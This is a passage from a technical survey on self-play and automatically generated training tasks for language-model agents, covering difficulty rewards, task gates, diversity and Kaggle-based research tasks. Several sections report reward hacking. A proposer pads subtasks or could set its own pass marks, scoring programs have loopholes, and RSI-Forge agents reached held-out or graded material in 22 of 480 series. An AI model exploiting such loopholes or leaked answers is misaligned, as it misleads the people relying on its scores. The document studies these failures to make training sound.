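Rutherford and colleagues arrived at the p(1 − p) rule while looking for a fault in methods that select training levels by regret. PAIRED measured regret with a second agent. Later methods instead estimated it from the trained agent's own forecasts of its score. One common estimate takes the best score the agent has reached on a level and subtracts its forecast. Another averages the amounts by which results beat the forecasts.

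Rutherford and colleagues tested both estimates on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot almost never solved to those it almost always solved, and compared the estimates with learnability, p(1 − p). The estimate based on the best score was unrelated to learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. The estimate based on forecast errors was weakly related to learnability, but so noisy that many mastered levels also scored highly. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they could already solve. The researchers suspect that the robot's forecasts were poor because it could see little of its surroundings.

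They replaced the regret estimates with a method they call Sampling For Learnability. With its standard settings, the method runs the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). For the next 50 training updates, half of each batch comes from these levels and half from new random levels. Then the method selects a new set of 1,000.

Rutherford and colleagues compared the methods by running each trained agent on 10,000 random levels known to be solvable, then looking at the levels where that agent did worst. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set, but agents trained by Sampling For Learnability did better on their worst levels. They also outperformed the alternatives in multi-robot navigation and on two sets of grid-based puzzles. Their advantage was smaller on a standard set of hand-made mazes, where most methods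 performed about equally well.

One of these experiments also tested 1 − p as a rule for choosing levels. With only solvable levels, the rule matched Sampling For Learnability. With unsolvable levels included, it did badly, because impossible levels get the highest score. Absolute Zero avoids this partly by giving no reward when every attempt fails. It also helps that Python has already produced an answer to each task, whereas a research task isn't guaranteed to have one.

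Exact regret can still be a good guide. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) calculated it for a set of mazes, and agents trained with it did better on their worst mazes than agents trained with p(1 − p). On a harder set of puzzles, where exact regret was unavailable, their method improved on earlier ones only when it used p(1 − p). This suggests that the problem Rutherford and colleagues found lies in the estimates of regret.

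### Long tasks and partial credit

The systems described so far score each attempt only as right or wrong. On long tasks this wastes information, because an attempt that nearly finished gets the same score as one that made no progress. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli et al., 2026) studies tasks of up to 30 or 40 steps in three text-based worlds: a household, a set of elementary science experiments, and a collection of simulated apps, such as ones for music and shared expenses.

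The Explorer-Zero proposer explores the environment, announces a task, and then carries it out. The system saves the resulting state of the environment, and a solver succeeds if it leaves the environment with the same changes. Because the proposer has already completed every task, a task with a solve rate of zero is still known to be possible.

Along the way, the proposer can also mark subtasks, and the system saves the state at each one. A solver earns 1 if it completes the task and otherwise earns the fraction of subtasks it reached. The proposer earns the R-Zero difficulty reward, based on eight solver attempts, plus 0.3 for each subtask it marks and 0.3 for each different type of action it uses.

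The partial credit matters because a group of attempts teaches the model nothing when all the scores are equal. With pass/fail scoring, a solve rate of 1% and groups of 16, this happens about 85% of the time. With groups of 64 it still happens 53% of the time, and getting below 5% takes at least 299 attempts per group. Credit for subtasks helps without adding attempts. If all 16 attempts fail but each has a 10% chance of completing one subtask first, the chance that all the scores are equal drops from 100% to about 19%.

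Self-play with these rewards raised the solver's success rate on unseen household tasks from 17% to 85%. A version of R-Zero adapted to the same environments, which treated the most common final state as correct, reached 24%. On the simulated apps, a 30-billion-parameter model completed 59.7% of tasks after self-play with these rewards, 62.7% after training on human-written tasks, and 69.2% after self-play followed by training on human-written tasks.

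Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On the simulated apps, a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring led to a completion rate of 29.5%. Adding exploration raised this to 45.8%, and then adding subtasks raised it to 59.7%. Subtasks changed both the tasks and the scoring, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from partial credit alone.

Rewarding subtasks also gives the proposer an incentive to add useless ones. A task that every solver fails earns the proposer 2.1 if it has four subtasks and three types of action, while a task of ideal difficulty with one subtask and one type of action earns 1.6. Liu and colleagues looked for padding and found that a larger share of the proposer's steps contributed to the final task with the subtask reward than without it. But the marked subtasks can still leave out the task's goal. In one of their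 example music tasks, the proposer marked subtasks for logging in, looking through the user's songs and creating a playlist, but not for adding the four songs that followed. A solver that completed all three subtasks and left the playlist empty would get the same full mark as one that finished the task.

### Research tasks and the pass mark

All of these rules need several attempts at a task before the proposer gets any reward. In the simulators that Rutherford and colleagues used, more attempts take little extra time because a graphics processor (GPU) can run many copies of the environment at once. Each attempt at the help-desk task takes a whole GPU for an hour, so a single update of the proposer, with eight attempts at each of 16 proposals, takes 128 GPU-hours. The whole household experiment in Explorer-Zero, with 100 updates of the proposer and 100 of the solver, took about 120 GPU-hours.

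Using fewer attempts per task would save compute but make the difficulty estimates much worse. With two attempts, the solver succeeds twice or fails twice on a task of ideal difficulty half of the time, and the proposer then earns no reward for it. Training the solver on the same attempts that measure a task's difficulty is a more promising way to save compute, but Explorer-Zero doesn't do this.

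A research task needs a pass mark, and the choice of mark also affects the proposer's reward, even when the task, the solver and the results stay the same. Suppose that eight attempts at the help-desk task with 500 labelled messages reach accuracies of 68, 70, 71, 73, 74, 76, 77 and 79%. With a pass mark of 70%, seven attempts succeed and the 1 − s rule gives a reward of 0.125. With a mark of 75%, three succeed and the reward is 0.625. At 78%, one succeeds and the reward is 0.875. At 80%, none succeed and the reward is zero.

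Rutherford and colleagues suggested avoiding pass marks by measuring how much scores vary between attempts, since p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail score. Monette and colleagues tried this and found that, in several environments, scores also varied widely on levels where agents did very badly. They therefore multiply the standard deviation of a level's scores by a bell-shaped weight, which is largest when the level's average score is close to the average over all levels. Suppose the level averages have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A level whose scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 5 then counts 30 times as much as a level whose scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 15. In the survival game Craftax, this rule outperformed the previous best method.

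The bell-shaped weight compares average scores across tasks, which makes sense only if the tasks share a scale. Research tasks often don't, because one may report accuracy and another an error to be minimized. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) handles a related problem. Its proposer suggests changes to how a model is trained rather than tasks, but its reward also depends on gains of very different sizes. The paper therefore gives each task its own scale, which is the larger of the standard deviation of three reference runs and the typical spread of the gains predicted for that task.

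Reference runs would also help set a pass mark, because they show how much scores vary by luck alone. If the eight help-desk results differ only because of their random starting weights, a pass mark in the middle of their scores would recreate the problem of DiCode's luck-based levels, and every rule in the table would keep rewarding the task.

A proposer that could choose its own pass marks would have an even easier way to earn rewards. It could take any task, including the help-desk messages with every letter "e" removed, and set the mark near the middle of the solver's recent results. The solve rate would then be close to 50%, and p(1 − p) would be near its maximum. A mark from outside the loop, such as the accuracy at which staff could stop sorting messages by hand, would at least tie success to something people want. But a person would have to supply a mark for each new task, and having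 a model write the tasks was partly meant to avoid that work.

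## Filtering out broken and repetitive tasks

A proposer rewarded for difficulty can earn that reward by writing a bad question. If a question can be read two ways, the solver's answers may split in half, and R-Zero's rule treats that split as ideal difficulty. A self-made curriculum can also fail when every task is sound but the tasks become so similar that the solver has nothing left to learn from them. Developers guard against bad questions with a gate, which filters proposed tasks before they enter training. Preventing repetition requires a way to measure variety, which is harder than it seems.

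### Rewards with and without a gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether a well-designed reward can make up for bad tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the deduction task from Absolute Zero, in which the solver predicts the output of a Python program, and varied three parts of the system:

1. The gate. When it is on, a task enters the training pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any proposal in the right format enters.
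2. The solver's reward. In one version, an answer earns 1 if it matches Python's output. In the other, the solver answers 16 times, and each answer earns the share of the 16 that agree with it. An answer that appears six times earns 6/16, right or wrong.
3. The proposer's reward. This is always 1 minus the solve rate over eight attempts, but the system measures the solve rate either against Python's output or against the answer that the proposer itself wrote down.

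The model has already seen a great deal of Python in training, and some Python programs have no fixed output. To control for both, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language with 15 operations and two integer variables, in which every valid expression has exactly one integer result. The table gives the share of test problems that the solver got right.

| Solver earns reward for | Proposer's solve rate uses | Gate | Python task | Twin task |
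|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct answers | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | True output | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | Proposer's own answer | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Correct answers | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Correct answers | Proposer's own answer | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Agreement | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Agreement | Proposer's own answer | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

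On the Python task, the solver learned in every run with the gate and fell below 0.01 in every run without it. In the third run, neither reward used a correct answer, yet the solver finished within four points of the best. Runs with and without the gate differed in the same way on tests of two related skills, finding a program's input and writing code.

Without the gate, even a solver rewarded for correct answers failed on Python, because the proposer wrote programs whose output can change from run to run. For example, if a program collects the help desk's category names into a set and prints it, Python may list the names in a different order each time. If the system records one order as the right answer, the solver's score depends on luck. The twin language rules out such programs, and solvers rewarded for correct answers ended about where they had started in that language. The twin's test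 had only 150 problems, so gaps of a few points in that column mean little.

Rewarding agreement among the solver's 16 attempts failed on both tasks. Training compares the attempts and reinforces the most common answer. Once all 16 give the same answer, each earns the full reward, so training has no differences to learn from and can't correct a mistake. After about 200 steps on the Python task, the attempts almost always agreed, and their shared answer was almost always wrong.

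Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a shared wrong answer, bad tasks received higher rewards than good ones. When a program is clear, an attempt that works through the code tends to reach the true output, which breaks the agreement around a popular wrong answer. When a program is ambiguous, careful work leads to no particular answer, so attempts don't converge on an alternative to the stock reply.

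With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the solver collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer was better informed, measuring difficulty against Python's real output instead of trusting its own answers. Pu and colleagues explain that an informed proposer concentrates on clean, well-formed programs, and that solvers reach consensus on these fastest, presumably because attempts at a clean program resemble one another. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ambiguous programs are the easiest to agree on, and the experiments can't show which effect is stronger because they compare whole training runs, not single tasks. On the twin task, though, the solver with the informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. The evidence is firmer that the harm depended on the missing gate, since with the gate on, solvers rewarded for agreement reached 0.67 on the Python task with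 either proposer.

### When the gate leaks

Real checks let some bad tasks through. To imitate this, Pu and colleagues gave each task that failed the check a fixed probability of being admitted anyway, called the leak rate. They used the version in which neither reward relied on true outputs.

A leak rate of 5% already distorted the solver's training signal, widening the gap between its agreement reward and its real accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy on separate test problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader test score, which mixed several kinds of problem, was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so someone watching only that score would have missed that the solver had lost the skill it was practising. Checking the agreement reward against known answers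 on a sample of training tasks would have revealed the problem much earlier.

Pu and colleagues also ran a strict gate for 150 steps and then let in 5% of the bad tasks. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the strict gate throughout. The drop is surprisingly large, since letting in the same share from the start had lowered accuracy by less than a point, and it may mean that single runs vary a good deal.

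Training on a fixed set of tasks tolerates more error than self-play does. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which a verifier that was wrong up to 15% of the time still gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. In self-play, a bad task also changes what the proposer writes next, so errors build on one another. According to research cited in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), training with random verifier errors still teaches the right behaviour as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, whereas errors that always favour the same wrong answer can stall training or make it collapse. Broken research tasks usually produce systematic errors, because a loophole in the scoring program is there on every attempt.

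### Tasks that grow alike

A strict gate doesn't ensure that the proposer keeps producing new problems. In the gated Python run with fully informed rewards, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, while new problems were still arriving, then improved slowly by repeating stored ones until about step 440, when it stopped improving. In the strictly gated run without true outputs in its rewards, fewer than 1% of late proposals entered the training pool. Loosening the gate didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time, as Schmidhuber proposed for PowerPlay.

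R-Zero already penalized repetition within a batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that this penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. They give two reasons. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds. It also compares wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and their wheels, even though both need the same pair of equations.

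Li and colleagues measured repetition across rounds in R-Zero by asking GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier ones. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over training. Their own system, R-Diverse, stores all accepted questions and lowers the proposer's reward when a new question is close to any one of them or to the collection as a whole. It measures closeness by method of solution instead of wording. A coding model translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and the system compares the programs. Repeated old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set.

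Duplicates in R-Diverse fell from 59% to 53%, which is better than R-Zero but still more than half. Its 4-billion-parameter model improved in each of five rounds and reached an average of 52.6 on mathematics tests. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and dropped to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. After three rounds, the two differed by only 1.6 points, so the main benefit was that training could continue for longer. Removing the memory lowered the score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1. The solver passed about half of each new set of questions, as intended. Li and colleagues acknowledge that translating questions into code may not work in fields that are hard to formalize.

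Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that R-Zero's proposer had settled into a narrow pattern by the second round. Measures of word overlap stayed flat, but the pattern showed up in estimates of how many distinct types of question a set contains and how much learnable structure it holds.

Their remedy leaves the reward unchanged and, for each batch, bans a random 15% or 25% of the tokens (words and word fragments) available to the proposer, apart from a few that the format requires. Because the banned set changes every time, the proposer can't rely on a fixed template. The method raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter solver from 39.4 with ordinary R-Zero to 43.8. The untrained model scored 38.9, so ordinary R-Zero gained almost nothing in this test. At 4 billion parameters, a 15% ban raised the score by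 one point and a 25% ban lowered it by nearly two. When an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver, the ban lowered the score by 1.4 points.

Banning a quarter of a model's vocabulary while it writes questions might add variety by adding nonsense. To check, Dineen and colleagues had another model judge the final questions, and the added variety remained among those it judged sound. At the larger size, the ban also roughly doubled the number of questions with both a usable difficulty and a correct answer, from 163 to 325. But 1,408 questions had a usable difficulty, so by the judge's count more than three quarters of their answers were wrong, and the set still needed filtering. To separate the quality of the questions from that of the answers, the researchers had a stronger model verify each final question set and trained fresh solvers on the questions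 that passed. The varied set still produced the better solver, scoring 41.3 against 38.2.

Outside examples also add variety, though a proposer may copy the ones it sees. *CompassPlay* treats the choice of whether to show them as part of reward design. In a small experiment in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), prompting with a whole set of 175 examples gave the widest spread of new questions, while questions grown from a single example stayed close to the original set.

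### Checks for a research task

The Python gate would reject most machine-learning research tasks because their results vary slightly from run to run. A gate for research tasks has to check for the same faults in other ways.

**Repeated scoring runs.** The scoring program should always return the same score for the same submission. The result of a whole experiment will vary, and the gate has to measure by how much. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) runs the unchanged starting configuration with several random seeds before it credits any improvement. Suppose that five runs of the help desk's starting classifier score 79.1, 79.6, 80.0, 80.4 and 80.9%. The standard deviation is 0.7 points, so a task that counts a gain of half a point as success would mostly reward luck. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that turns papers into research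 tasks, includes a test of whether differences in performance exceed the variation between repeated evaluations. Solvers need to make the same check. In those tasks, 73% of the improvements that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted were smaller than the standard error reported with them, compared with 44% for the stronger Claude Opus 5.

A repeatable score can still be wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026) repeated 225 scoring runs and found no variation. But in a hand-checked sample of 20 environments, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an output format that the instructions left unclear.

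The gate can test for broken tasks by submitting trivial solutions. For the help desk, these could be an empty file, a classifier that always answers "billing", and the unchanged starting code. If any of them earns credit for an improvement, the task is broken. In *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that makes tasks from scientific code, auditors checked that each scoring program accepted the reference answer and rejected at least two wrong ones, including a plausible mistake where possible.

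Established benchmarks often fail such tests. *Veritas* (2026) examined the scoring programs for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam and found that 27 accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In another benchmark, DeepSWE, the scoring programs for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the correct code change with one piece removed. One scoring program for a survival analysis passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers. Machine-made tasks can be worse. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), a model reviewed several collections of generated command-line tasks. In the cleanest collection, it judged only 35.8% of tasks free of defects and found the verifier too weak in 40.4%.

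The gate also needs a good solution that passes, because otherwise it can't tell a hard task from an impossible one. In RSI-Forge, a second agent implements the paper's method without seeing the first agent's version, and the task is kept only if the result beats the starting solution. In the ProbeAgent audit, reference solutions passed in all nine environments that no tested agent had solved, which showed that those tasks were solvable. But a reference solution tests only one way to solve a task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore also ran live agents on its tasks, and gave one agent a list of known reward hacks to try.

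**The gate should check for leaked answers** by searching everything the solver can read for test data, reference answers and scoring code. For the help desk, this includes checking whether any of the 2,000 test messages appear among the 20,000 old ones. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) also searches for the tolerances within which a scoring program accepts an answer. When a task comes from a paper, revealing the paper's method is a leak too, and *Scientist World* (2026) instructs its final checking agent to keep the method out of the task description. A search before training won't catch everything. RSI-Forge removes the test data from disk before submitted code runs, but agents still reached held-out material or another run's graded record in 22 of 480 series of attempts. The effect on typical scores was tiny, although agents in training would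 have more opportunity to learn to exploit such leaks.

**New tasks should be compared with old ones.** Wording is a poor guide to similarity, as it was in R-Zero. Sorting support messages into ten categories sounds different from sorting film reviews into ten genres, but the same classifier may solve both. R-Diverse's approach would compare the solutions, which for research tasks could mean the code of the best attempt so far. *Enhanced POET* offers another test that needs no code, which is whether a group of solvers ranks in the same order on both tasks. New tasks should also be compared with the problems reserved for the final evaluation. Zhang and colleagues removed environments built from repositories that matched, or nearly matched, those behind their test benchmarks.

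These checks are programs and model judgments, so they also make mistakes. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that fixed rules missed many defects in simulated websites, while a single pass by a language model found more but also changed things that weren't broken. Combining the two worked better than either alone. In RSI-Forge, 79% of the accepted tasks had needed at least one repair, and the most common problem was a check that couldn't detect the failure it was meant to catch. After automatic checking, Zhang and colleagues had people with relevant research training review 600 of their environments, and 573 passed. If the other 4.5% is typical, a collection of 97,659 environments contains about 4,400 that are flawed or can't be verified. Their collection is fixed, so these errors don't affect what a proposer writes next, whereas in self-play they would.

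### Sound tasks and worthwhile tasks

The help-desk task with every letter "e" deleted could pass all of these checks. Its score is repeatable, a trivial classifier fails, a real one succeeds, the answers are hidden, and no earlier task resembles it. Many gates are less strict. Cai and colleagues require only that a task runs from start to finish and returns a finite score.

RSI-Forge found that automatic checks can miss weaknesses in a task. Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields rated 90 tasks that had passed every automatic check, on scales from 1 to 5. They gave high marks for the room to improve on the starting solution (4.81) and for how well the scores separated good attempts from bad (4.74), which are the qualities that such checks test. They gave an average of only 3.09 for whether a task needed more than one good idea, while three AI judges gave 3.98. Some of this gap may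 exist because the experts, unlike the AI judges, had seen how solvers performed. In one task, the construction agent had replaced real recordings of brain activity with small artificial datasets to fit the computing budget. The task ran correctly but had lost much of the original problem. The expert gave it 2 for faithfulness to the paper, and the AI judges gave it 4.5.

In fields without a verifier, a proposer has no equivalent of the Python gate. A survey of self-play research by Yu and colleagues found it concentrated in domains where a program can check the answer. They argue that in other domains difficulty is hard to define, and a proposer with no outside correction drifts toward neat, familiar tasks close to its original training data. The help desk's invoice question comes from such a field, so a gate that requires a working scoring program would reject it, however useful the answer.

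A model can act as the judge, using a written list of criteria. Yu and colleagues tested this on 150 pairs of answers in which the worse answer was superficially appealing, for example because it was longer or sounded more confident. Without criteria, the best judge in the final results, GPT-OSS-120B, picked the better answer half the time, no better than chance. With criteria, it was right 84% of the time. The remaining errors all favoured surface features that a proposer or solver could learn to supply, and training amplifies systematic errors like these.

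## Building practice tasks from datasets

When practice tasks like the help desk's use a public dataset, a program can score them, so no model has to judge. Training on such tasks used to depend on a few hand-picked problems. *ML-Agent* (2025) drew 10,000 examples of expert work from only nine machine-learning tasks. Newer pipelines use a strong language model to turn hundreds or thousands of datasets into tasks for a weaker one. The weaker model only attempts the tasks, so this isn't self-play, but anyone who wants a proposer to invent research tasks will face the same practical problems.

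### From a topic to a running task

Cai and colleagues begin their ML-AutoResearch pipeline by prompting GPT-5 for 20 machine-learning topics at a time. The prompt includes the topics the model has already named, so that it doesn't repeat them.

GPT-5 then turns each topic into a task by writing a description, picking a metric and naming a dataset. It can search Hugging Face, a public site where people share datasets and models, and its instructions let it change the topic slightly to fit the data it finds. For example, a topic like sorting support messages might become sorting a bank's messages into the bank's categories, if those are the labelled messages available. If no dataset matches closely enough, the pipeline drops the topic. Otherwise it downloads a few example rows so that GPT-5 can write code for the dataset's actual columns. Some topics, such as simple two-player games, need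 no dataset and skip the search and download.

Next, GPT-5 writes the starting code, the scoring program and a settings file with a time limit. Errors can enter at every step, so the pipeline has GPT-5 attempt the task once, and accepts the task if the attempt raises no error and ends with a finite score. If the attempt fails, the pipeline randomly chooses either to show GPT-5 the error message and have it repair the code, or to discard the code and have it start again from the description. The pipeline drops the task after a set number of failures. Cai and colleagues found that always repairing tends to leave the pipeline stuck with a flawed design, while always restarting throws away useful work. Mixing the two produced more working tasks from the same topics.

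Of 1,000 topics, 86 had no suitable dataset and another 359 never produced a working environment. That left 555 tasks, which no person checked.

### Which attempts the student learned from

To measure how hard the tasks were, Cai and colleagues ran GPT-5 on each one up to 256 times. It improved on the starting code in 360 tasks, consistently in 175 and occasionally in 185. In another 123 it produced valid submissions but no improvement, and in the remaining 72 it produced no valid submissions.

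Cai and colleagues used the recorded attempts to train smaller models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the recorded actions. They collected about 34,000 attempts and kept about 17,000. Keeping only the attempts that beat the starting code worked better than keeping all of them or keeping those that scored well relative to other attempts at the same task. They also discarded attempts longer than 32,768 tokens, about 35% of the raw recordings. Truncating them instead gave more training examples but a worse model.

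Because the filter keeps only successful attempts, the 195 unimproved tasks, more than a third of the working tasks, produced no training examples for the student. Cai and colleagues present these tasks as evidence that the collection reaches the limit of GPT-5's ability. Some may be hard, but in others the starting code may already score close to the best achievable, and some of the 72 without a valid submission may be broken.

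The students were three versions of the open model Qwen3, and Cai and colleagues tested them on three benchmarks:

- On MLGym, a set of 13 tasks that includes image classification, house prices and small games, the average score rose by 5.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 8-billion one and 5.9% for the 14-billion one. When the researchers repeated the training of the two larger models with different random seeds, the gains averaged 4.4% and 4.0%.
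- On MLAgentBench, the normalized scores rose from 0.000 to 0.101, from 0.044 to 0.215 and from 0.126 to 0.420. Scores on this benchmark varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 for the trained models.
- On Karpathy's autoresearch program, the trained models lowered the error of a small language model about 5% further than the untrained ones, and did so on their first attempt.

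Much of the improvement came from producing valid results more often. On a task of classifying pictures of clothing, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model produced no valid results in three runs, while the trained one produced three. Untrained models tended to repeat the same useless edit until their budget ran out, whereas trained models failed mostly because they submitted files in the wrong format. Some results got worse, such as the smallest model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, which fell from 83% to 54%. Cai and colleagues say that imitation teaches a model to carry out and refine experiments but doesn't directly train it to explore or have new ideas.

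### Tiny datasets for fast practice

Reinforcement learning would let the student practise for itself, but it needs many fresh attempts, and each one may train several models. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a single run of an agent's code took an average of 196 seconds on 60 tasks taken from real competitions. Shrinking the datasets would save time but make the original pass marks meaningless, because people had set them on the full data. So the researchers had language models generate small synthetic datasets.

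The pipeline starts from a real competition and reduces it to an outline that includes details such as the type of data and the number of categories. It then moves the outline to another field and makes up a hidden rule that determines the right answers. For example, a task about recognizing animals in photographs becomes a task about grading road damage. A program draws the road images, measures how much of each one consists of edges, adds blur, and sets the damage grade from the edge measurement. Each dataset has between 50 and 200 examples, compared with an average of 4 million in the original competitions.

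The same program also trains several methods on the new data, from crude to sophisticated, and uses their scores as pass marks. The pipeline keeps a task only if the more sophisticated methods score higher and the best score beats random predictions. It produced 848 training tasks from 60 competitions, and an agent's code took 14 seconds on average to run on them. To test whether the tasks measured real ability, Zhou and colleagues ran four established models on 64 of them and compared the models in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 93% of its comparisons and GPT-4o mini 26%, with the other two in between, as expected from their general ability.

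Training on these tasks improved results on real competitions, although the test included only 22, so each extra medal adds 4.5 percentage points to the medal rate. The 8-billion-parameter model went from three medals to five, the 14-billion one from four to five, and the 30-billion one from three to six. The gains also depended on the program that ran the agent. With AIDE, which the training hadn't used, the 30-billion-parameter model won three medals both before and after training. With another program, AIRA, it went from four to six.

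For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained the same models to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 60 original competitions. The resulting models did poorly when the surrounding program changed. On a separate set of 62 competitions, the 30-billion-parameter model submitted a valid answer 71% of the time before training, 18% after imitation and 84% after reinforcement learning on the invented tasks. Practice on artificial problems can apparently teach skills that carry over to real ones. But a language model puts a rule into every invented dataset, so an agent never has to find out whether the data contain an answer at all.

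### Tasks from Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, is the richest source of ready-made problems. Each competition comes with a task description, data, a metric, a computing environment and a submission format (*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, 2026). Kaggle awards bronze, silver and gold medals for the best results, so researchers can compare agents with people. *MLE-bench* (2024) turned 75 hand-picked competitions into a benchmark for agents. The 22 easiest make up MLE-Bench Lite, which Zhou and colleagues used.

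Other projects have turned competitions and datasets into training tasks. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) began with about 600 competitions, which its researchers reviewed by hand for clear descriptions, available data and sensible metrics. Kaggle users also upload datasets that have no competition attached. *MLE-Smith* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write 606 competition-style tasks for 224 real-world datasets. Eight language models' scores on these tasks correlated strongly with their scores on tasks designed by people.

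Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontis-MA1*, combined these approaches in a collection of 5,758 tasks called OpenMLE-Gym:

- 156 tasks come from existing papers and benchmarks, selected by hand. These have the most reliable designs but are the hardest to get more of.
- 3,362 come from Kaggle datasets by way of MLE-Smith. They cover the widest range of data, but a model made up the objectives, so their quality varies more.
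- 2,240 come from Kaggle competitions, where people wrote the problem and chose the metric.

After the automatic checks, a language model reviews each task for targets that a trivial rule could predict, too little data, leaked answers and labelling errors. Only tasks with its highest recommendation are kept.

The researchers used the collection to train Frontis-MA1, a model that works inside a search program. The program keeps a population of solutions and calls the model to write a new one, improve or debug an existing one, or combine two. The model first learned these four jobs from 26,259 examples, most of them written by GLM-4.7, and then practised them through reinforcement learning. To put different metrics on one scale, training converts each score to a reward between 0 and 1, using the best scores so far on the same task. If the help desk's best classifier so far reaches 86% and the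 sixteenth best 82%, an attempt at 80% gets a reward of 0. The scale rises as the model improves, so the task doesn't need a fixed pass mark.

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) built far fewer tasks and checked them more closely. Its pipeline started from a catalogue of 11,649 competition entries and by default considered only finished competitions with at least 50 teams and no more than 200 gigabytes of data. Separate language-model agents analysed the data, wrote the scoring program and repaired whatever failed when the task ran. This produced 160 tasks. People reviewed them all and rejected six for faulty labels or scoring. The researchers also added 134 tasks from MLE-Dojo and some built from scientific papers, as in Scientist World.

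The table shows the share of MLE-Bench Lite competitions in which each model won a medal, before and after training.

| Trained by | Parameters (billions) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 8 | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 14 | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 30 | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| Yang, Jiang and colleagues | 30 | 34.9% | 53.0% |
| Yang, Jiang and colleagues | 35 | 39.4% | 60.6% |
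| Du and colleagues | 35 | 37.9% | 72.7% |

The rows aren't a fair comparison of the task collections. The two 30-billion-parameter models are closely related, but their scores before training differ by 21 points, largely because Yang, Jiang and colleagues ran theirs inside a more elaborate search program. A stronger version of that program raised the trained 35-billion-parameter model's score from 60.6% to 71.2% with no further training.

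The last two rows do start from the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Du and colleagues got the larger gain with about a twentieth as many Kaggle tasks. This suggests that the number of tasks matters less than how a model learns from them, although their agent also had a more powerful GPU at test time. Their breakdown by stage supports this. Training on general coding and tool-use examples unrelated to the Kaggle tasks raised the medal rate from 37.9% to 47.0%. Imitating a stronger model on machine-learning and scientific tasks raised it to 62.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 72.7%.

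The reinforcement learning design made a large difference. A run can last 12 hours and include many experiments. When Du and colleagues based the reward on the outcome of the whole run, the medal rate fell to 56.1% with one standard algorithm and 60.6% with another, both below the model's starting rate. Their own method uses the result of each experiment to reward the decisions made since the previous one, with a small bonus if the score went up and a small penalty if it went down.

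Both 35-billion-parameter models also improved on a set of ten tasks from NatureBench, which tests whether an agent can equal results published in Nature-family journals. The model trained by Du and colleagues matched or beat the published result on seven tasks, up from four, and beat it by more than 10% on five, up from none. Frontis-MA1 matched or beat the published result on seven tasks, up from five, and beat it by more than 10% on three, up from two. The tasks came from several sciences, so the skill isn't limited to Kaggle, but each task still came with a metric and a target.

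### Making the score trustworthy

Kaggle usually keeps the correct answers to its test data private, even after a competition ends. The pipelines therefore split the original training data, whose answers are public, into a new training set and a new test set. The agent receives the test questions, but only the scoring program can read the answers. OpenMLE-Gym splits the data the same way every time, so all attempts face the same test. The pipeline of Du and colleagues also checks that no record's identifier appears on both sides of the split and that the labels aren't trivial. The identifier check can miss some leaks. For example, if a help-desk customer sent the same complaint twice, the two messages would have different identifiers and could end up on opposite sides of the split.

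Repeated scoring can also weaken a hidden test. Because ML-AutoResearch counts only an agent's best submission, some of the apparent improvement may be luck. If an agent submits ten equally good classifiers that make different mistakes, the best of the ten scores will overstate how good any of them is. Du and colleagues instead had agents judge their solutions using only the data they could see, then choose one to submit. An agent tested this way has to learn to tell a real improvement from a lucky one, as researchers do.

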